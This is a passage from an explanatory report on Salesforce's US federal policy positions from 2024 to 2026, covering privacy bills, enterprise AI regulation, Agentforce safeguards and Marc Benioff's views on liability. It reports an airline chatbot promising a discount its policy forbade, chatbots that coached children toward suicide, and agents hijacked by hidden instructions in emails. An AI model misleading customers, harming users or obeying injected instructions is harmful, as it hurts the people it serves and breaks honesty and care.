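In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges new name scope members* described as a pivot away from "safety". The consortium kept its old name until the spring of 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and said it would focus on AI measurement, innovation and adoption while continuing some of its earlier work.

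ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reported that the new consortium has six task groups, one of which is working on a preliminary draft standard for testing and evaluating AI. The consortium will also promote American AI technology, so its mission suits Salesforce, which sells AI, better than a focus on safety alone would.

Organisations can join if they have expertise, products, data or models to contribute, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium Seeks New Members*. Existing members did not have to reapply, but had to sign an amendment accepting the wider scope. Salesforce was a member in 2024, but it is not clear whether it signed the amendment, so it may no longer belong.

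Of all NIST's work, its work on AI agents is now the closest to Salesforce's business. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) issued a request for information on how to secure agents, including against attackers who hide instructions in material that an agent reads. A customer service agent that reads incoming emails and has access to customer records is an obvious target. It is unclear whether Salesforce responded to the request.

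The centre may since have changed its name again. On 24 November 2026, NIST used the acronym "CAISSI" in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) when it asked for comments on another draft.

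## Salesforce's federal positions from 2024 to 2026

### The American Privacy Rights Act

Congress tried again on 7 April 2024, when Maria Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). Cantwell had refused to accept ADPPA two years earlier, so her support removed one of the main obstacles. Salesforce called the draft "critical progress" in a note dated 29 May, which it added to the top of its February 2023 interview with Britan and Gamble. It also said the AI revolution made nationwide privacy protections "even more necessary". The note did not explain why, although Britan had given Congress his reasons a year before, and it did not mention preemption or private lawsuits.

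The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, was less pleased. In a letter for a Senate hearing that July, it agreed that the country needed a privacy law and wanted Congress to pass one before any AI-specific law. But it opposed private lawsuits and thought APRA's preemption clause was too weak. The bill would have displaced only state laws "covered by the provisions" of the Act, and the Supreme Court had held that such wording displaces a state law only if the federal rules "substantially subsume" its subject. The Chamber wanted Congress to displace every state law "related to" data privacy and security.

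If a state banned the sale of location data, the Chamber's wording would override the ban because it concerns data privacy. Under APRA's wording, a court would first have to decide whether the federal Act already covered the subject thoroughly enough. The Chamber also argued that courts would read APRA's many exceptions, such as those for consumer protection and health data, as a sign that Congress had not meant federal law to govern the whole field.

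The Chamber was right that its preemption wording would be stronger than APRA's, but it probably exaggerated how weak APRA's was. A federal law on collecting, sharing and deleting personal data would cover most of what the states' comprehensive privacy laws do, so the uncertainty was mainly about narrower state laws. ADPPA had used the same phrase as APRA, and California's officials had opposed that bill for displacing too much state law. Salesforce had told Congress it would accept ADPPA's compromise if necessary, so it was more flexible on preemption than the Chamber.

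APRA failed largely because Republican leaders in the House opposed it. The sponsors had already cut the civil rights section and the rules on assessing algorithms, which lost them the support of civil rights groups and did not win over those leaders. On 27 June 2024, the House Energy and Commerce Committee cancelled its vote shortly before the session was due to start, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Salesforce had praised the earlier draft, and the parts the sponsors removed were close to those Britan had singled out for praise in ADPPA.

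### Enterprise AI and consumer AI

While APRA was still before Congress, Salesforce published a white paper on how governments should regulate AI. *Enterprise AI Needs a Nuanced Policy Approach* announced the paper on 20 May 2024. Salesforce wanted policymakers to distinguish enterprise AI, its term for AI sold to organisations for defined business uses, from consumer AI that anyone can use.

Salesforce drew five contrasts between enterprise and consumer AI. First, companies design enterprise AI for business settings, while consumer AI is open to all. Second, an enterprise application handles a narrower range of inputs and outputs, which makes misuse less likely. Third, enterprise systems typically run on curated data that business customers have agreed to provide, so they should invent fewer facts. Fourth, suppliers of enterprise AI often have a commercial incentive to add safeguards for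 privacy, security and accuracy. Fifth, these suppliers have to satisfy contracts and procurement rules, whereas consumers cannot negotiate a chatbot's terms.

Salesforce therefore concluded that governments should regulate AI according to its use. It said rules should focus on uses likely to do significant harm to a person's rights and freedoms, including financial and physical harm, discrimination and loss of privacy. It also proposed separate definitions for developers, deployers and distributors of AI. The distributor category could cover companies like Salesforce that sell products built around another company's model, which helps with a problem Eric Loeb had left open in 2023.

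The contrasts in context and data are persuasive. A program that answers questions about one shop's deliveries gives people fewer chances to misuse it than a general chatbot does, and its operator can check its answers against the shop's records. The contrast in safeguards is weaker, because consumer AI companies also have reputations to protect.

The differences in audience and contract mostly concern the organisation that buys the software, but the software often affects other people. A bank can negotiate over an AI system that helps it assess loan applications, but the applicants cannot, and they may not even know the system exists. Organisations use enterprise software for many of the decisions that BSA itself regards as high-risk. Even if an enterprise system makes fewer mistakes than a consumer chatbot, each mistake may do more harm.

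### A test of the lower-risk claim

AI agents that deal with the public make the distinction even harder to draw, because the buyer is a business but the user is a consumer. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, had a business owner, a narrow purpose and a written policy to follow, but it told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the policy did not allow. A Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate him. Salesforce cited the incident in its magazine as evidence of "how far we still need to go".

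The airline chatbot's mistake shows that software labeled "enterprise" can still go wrong. The passenger's protection came from his right to take the airline to a tribunal. He was not a party to any contract between the airline and a software supplier. This was one old mistake by another company's chatbot, so it does not show how often Salesforce's agents go wrong.

Salesforce responded to such concerns in a second paper, on agents and public policy, which it announced on 6 February 2025 in *AI Agents Are a Door to Economic Growth; Policymakers Hold the Key* (2025). The company wanted agents to work within set limits, rely on trusted business data and hand tasks over to people smoothly. It also wanted users to know when they were dealing with an agent, and regulators to be able to find out how an agent had done its job.

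The Spanish edition, Salesforce's *La Próxima Frontera en la IA Empresarial* (2025), describes the safeguards in Agentforce, the company's agent product. Customers can specify in ordinary language what an agent may do and when it must pass a case to a person. Agentforce looks up a customer's own data before answering and records the agent's actions. Salesforce tested its agents with more than 8,000 hostile inputs before launch but did not report how many succeeded. It maintained that products like Agentforce were generally less risky than consumer AI, for much the same reasons as in 2024.

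The paper also divides responsibility for an agent among three companies. If an airline bought an agent from Salesforce that ran on another company's language model, Salesforce would recommend safe settings and evaluate them. The model's developer would describe the model and explain how it reaches decisions. The airline would control how the agent used its data and where it deployed the agent.

This division is sensible as far as it goes, because each company gets the job it knows most about, but the passenger still needs to know whom to hold responsible. The agent could invent a discount even if each company had done its job reasonably well, and Salesforce did not explain who should pay in that case. It would be simplest for the passenger to claim from the airline, which could then recover the money from its suppliers if they were at fault and its contracts allowed it.

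Salesforce also warned against AI laws that would make processors monitor or alter their customers' data. It argued that such laws would give more companies access to personal data, and so give attackers more ways in. This is a good reason to keep Salesforce's staff out of an airline's passenger records, but it hardly justifies excusing Salesforce from testing an agent, since it can do much of that testing with made-up passengers.

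By the end of 2025 Salesforce was describing the risks more bluntly. *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025) stated that language models produce "likely outcomes, not guaranteed ones". Salesforce considered this acceptable when little was at stake, but "a liability" in a company's core operations. It proposed letting the model interpret a request and having conventional software, which follows fixed rules, carry out any critical action.

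This would help a great deal with agents that take actions. An airline could block every refund that its policy forbids, even if the model made a mistake. But blocking refunds would not by itself stop the agent from promising one in conversation, which is closer to what happened at Air Canada. To prevent that, the airline would also have to check the agent's answers or restrict it to approved wording on matters such as refunds.

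Salesforce was selling Agentforce as the solution, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses of language models used on their own. But its account is hard to reconcile with the idea that enterprise AI is less risky as a category. The business setting makes mistakes more serious, and the safety comes from the limits that a company builds around the model. A regulator would do better to examine those limits and the decisions involved than to ask whether the buyer is a business.

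### The Trump administration and state AI laws

Soon after returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump ordered a new AI plan intended to strengthen American dominance and remove burdensome requirements. On 6 February, the day Salesforce announced its agents paper, the government asked for public comments on the plan. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. None from Salesforce has been found, though one could easily be missed among so many. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025) responded on 12 March. Its first recommendation was that federal agencies adopt trustworthy and secure AI more quickly.

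Salesforce had asked for much the same in its agents paper. It wanted governments to take an "AI first" approach to public administration, appoint chief AI officers and make procurement rules more flexible. It also suggested a national fund to help businesses, especially smaller ones, adopt AI. Loeb's 2023 statement had mostly concerned rules for AI companies, but Salesforce thought policymakers should now look beyond regulating how companies build AI. It still wanted privacy laws and disclosure rules, but many of its new requests would directly increase demand for its products.

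The administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) includes a statement from Sabastian Niles, Salesforce's president and chief legal officer, who welcomed the plan's "strong emphasis on AI adoption, workforce readiness, and government modernization". Niles did not mention privacy law or the states, but the Chamber's Neil Bradley complained in his statement of "conflicting state-level laws". Niles's three sentences show which parts of the plan Salesforce chose to applaud publicly, but they are not a full account of its views, because the White House was collecting praise.

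By then, whether federal law should override state AI laws had become a major dispute. Some Republicans had tried to use a budget bill to impose a moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Axios, 2025). The administration then pursued the same aim through an executive order in December 2025 and, later, a proposed framework for federal legislation.

Even if Congress adopted the framework, companies would still face federal scrutiny of their AI. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) noted that the order told the Federal Trade Commission to explain how its ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models. The firm advised companies to keep records of how their systems reach decisions, as their main defence against the commission. Agentforce produces such records, so this compliance task could also help Salesforce sell its software.

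Salesforce does not appear to have taken a public position on displacing state AI laws. Its argument for a single privacy law would seem to apply to AI as well, but it could support ADPPA and oppose a moratorium on state AI laws without contradicting itself. ADPPA would have replaced state privacy laws with detailed federal duties, while a moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them with anything comparable.

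### Benioff on regulation and lawsuits

Marc Benioff was more outspoken than his company was in its policy papers. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), he talked about AI models that had coached children towards suicide. "It can't just be growth at any cost," he told CNBC, according to Tech.co's *Salesforce CEO*. "There has to be some regulation."

He was most specific about Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. He said that technology companies hate every regulation except that one, because it "basically says they're not responsible". Quartz reported that he thought the law probably needed reshaping so that it would not protect the developer of a model that encouraged a child's suicide.

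Benioff may have overstated how much protection the law gives AI companies. Section 230 covers material that someone else provides, but a chatbot generates its own replies, so courts could find its developer liable under current law. Congress still has good reason to settle the matter, because otherwise bereaved families may have to spend years arguing about it.

In September Benioff put much more weight on lawsuits. Herrera (2026), in *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*, summed up his message as "Regulate yourselves or get sued". The Business Index's *Marc Benioff Says AI Firms Should Regulate Themselves or Get Sued* (2026) reported that he wanted AI companies to face liability for harm, "not new regulation". He spoke during Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, where he also interviewed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei called for more transparency and stronger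 safety practices across the industry, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026).

Benioff's position has changed less since January than it appears. Narrowing Section 230 would make AI companies easier to sue, so he favoured liability both times. He seems to have dropped only his call for regulation.

Unlike regulation, liability does not require Congress to predict every way in which AI could go wrong, and it makes companies pay for the harm they cause. But lawsuits come after the harm, and they work only if the victims know who caused it. The parents of a child who confided in a chatbot may find the conversations, but a job applicant rejected by a biased screening system will probably never learn why. The impact assessments that Britan had asked Congress to require are meant to catch such problems in advance.

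Benioff's September position therefore fits poorly with the one Salesforce had given Congress and repeated in its papers. He was also more enthusiastic about lawsuits than Salesforce had been on privacy. As with his attacks on Facebook in 2018, the companies with the most to lose were in a different business from his. Developers of consumer chatbots would face the suits over harm to children, while a shopper misled by an Agentforce agent would probably sue the retailer first.

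### The Secure Data Act

House Republicans took up privacy legislation again in 2026 with the Secure Data Act. At a subcommittee hearing on 3 June, BSA's Kate Goodloe urged lawmakers to move the bill forward. Salesforce was on BSA's list of more than 40 members, along with Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

*Testimony of Kate Goodloe* (2026) presented the bill as a national version of the laws states had already passed. When the committee approved ADPPA in July 2022, only California's comprehensive privacy law was in effect. By June 2026, 22 states had passed such laws, and all but California's had the same basic structure. State legislators had also amended these laws at least 29 times, so the differences between them were growing.

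Under the bill, people could see, correct and delete their data, and take a copy elsewhere. They could opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and some kinds of profiling. Companies would need consent to use sensitive data, such as a person's religion or immigration status. They would also have to keep data secure, limit its reuse and let people appeal refused requests. Data brokers would have to register.

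Goodloe praised the bill for separating controllers from processors. One of the processors in her example supplied a manufacturer with customer relationship management software, which is Salesforce's original business. Under the bill, as under ADPPA, a processor that started making its own decisions about the data would take on a controller's duties.

The bill differs from ADPPA in ways that should trouble anyone persuaded by Britan's 2023 testimony. Much of the Secure Data Act, as Goodloe described it, depends on people reading notices and opting out, an approach Britan thought had failed. Goodloe's list of companies' duties also doesn't include impact assessments, though the list may be incomplete.

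She did list a ban on processing data in violation of anti-discrimination laws. Such processing is already illegal, so the ban would mainly add another way to enforce those laws. A privacy advocate could reasonably object to giving up stronger state protections for this bill, though people in the 28 states without a comprehensive privacy law would gain rights.

Goodloe wanted a federal law to preempt the states' comprehensive privacy laws without weakening the protections they provide. That is hard to do with one national standard because the states' protections differ, and any standard below the strictest state's would reduce protections for that state's residents. She did not discuss who should enforce the law or whether individuals should be able to sue.

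Goodloe also told members that the bill would need support from both parties to pass, and hoped they could make it bipartisan. It is unclear how far the bill has advanced since the hearing, or whether Salesforce has taken a position on it in its own name. BSA's support is weak evidence of Salesforce's view, particularly since the bill appears to leave out assessments that the company had asked for. Salesforce's federal lobbying reports could show whether it has worked on the bill, because companies have to disclose the specific issues they lobby on, though not which side they took.
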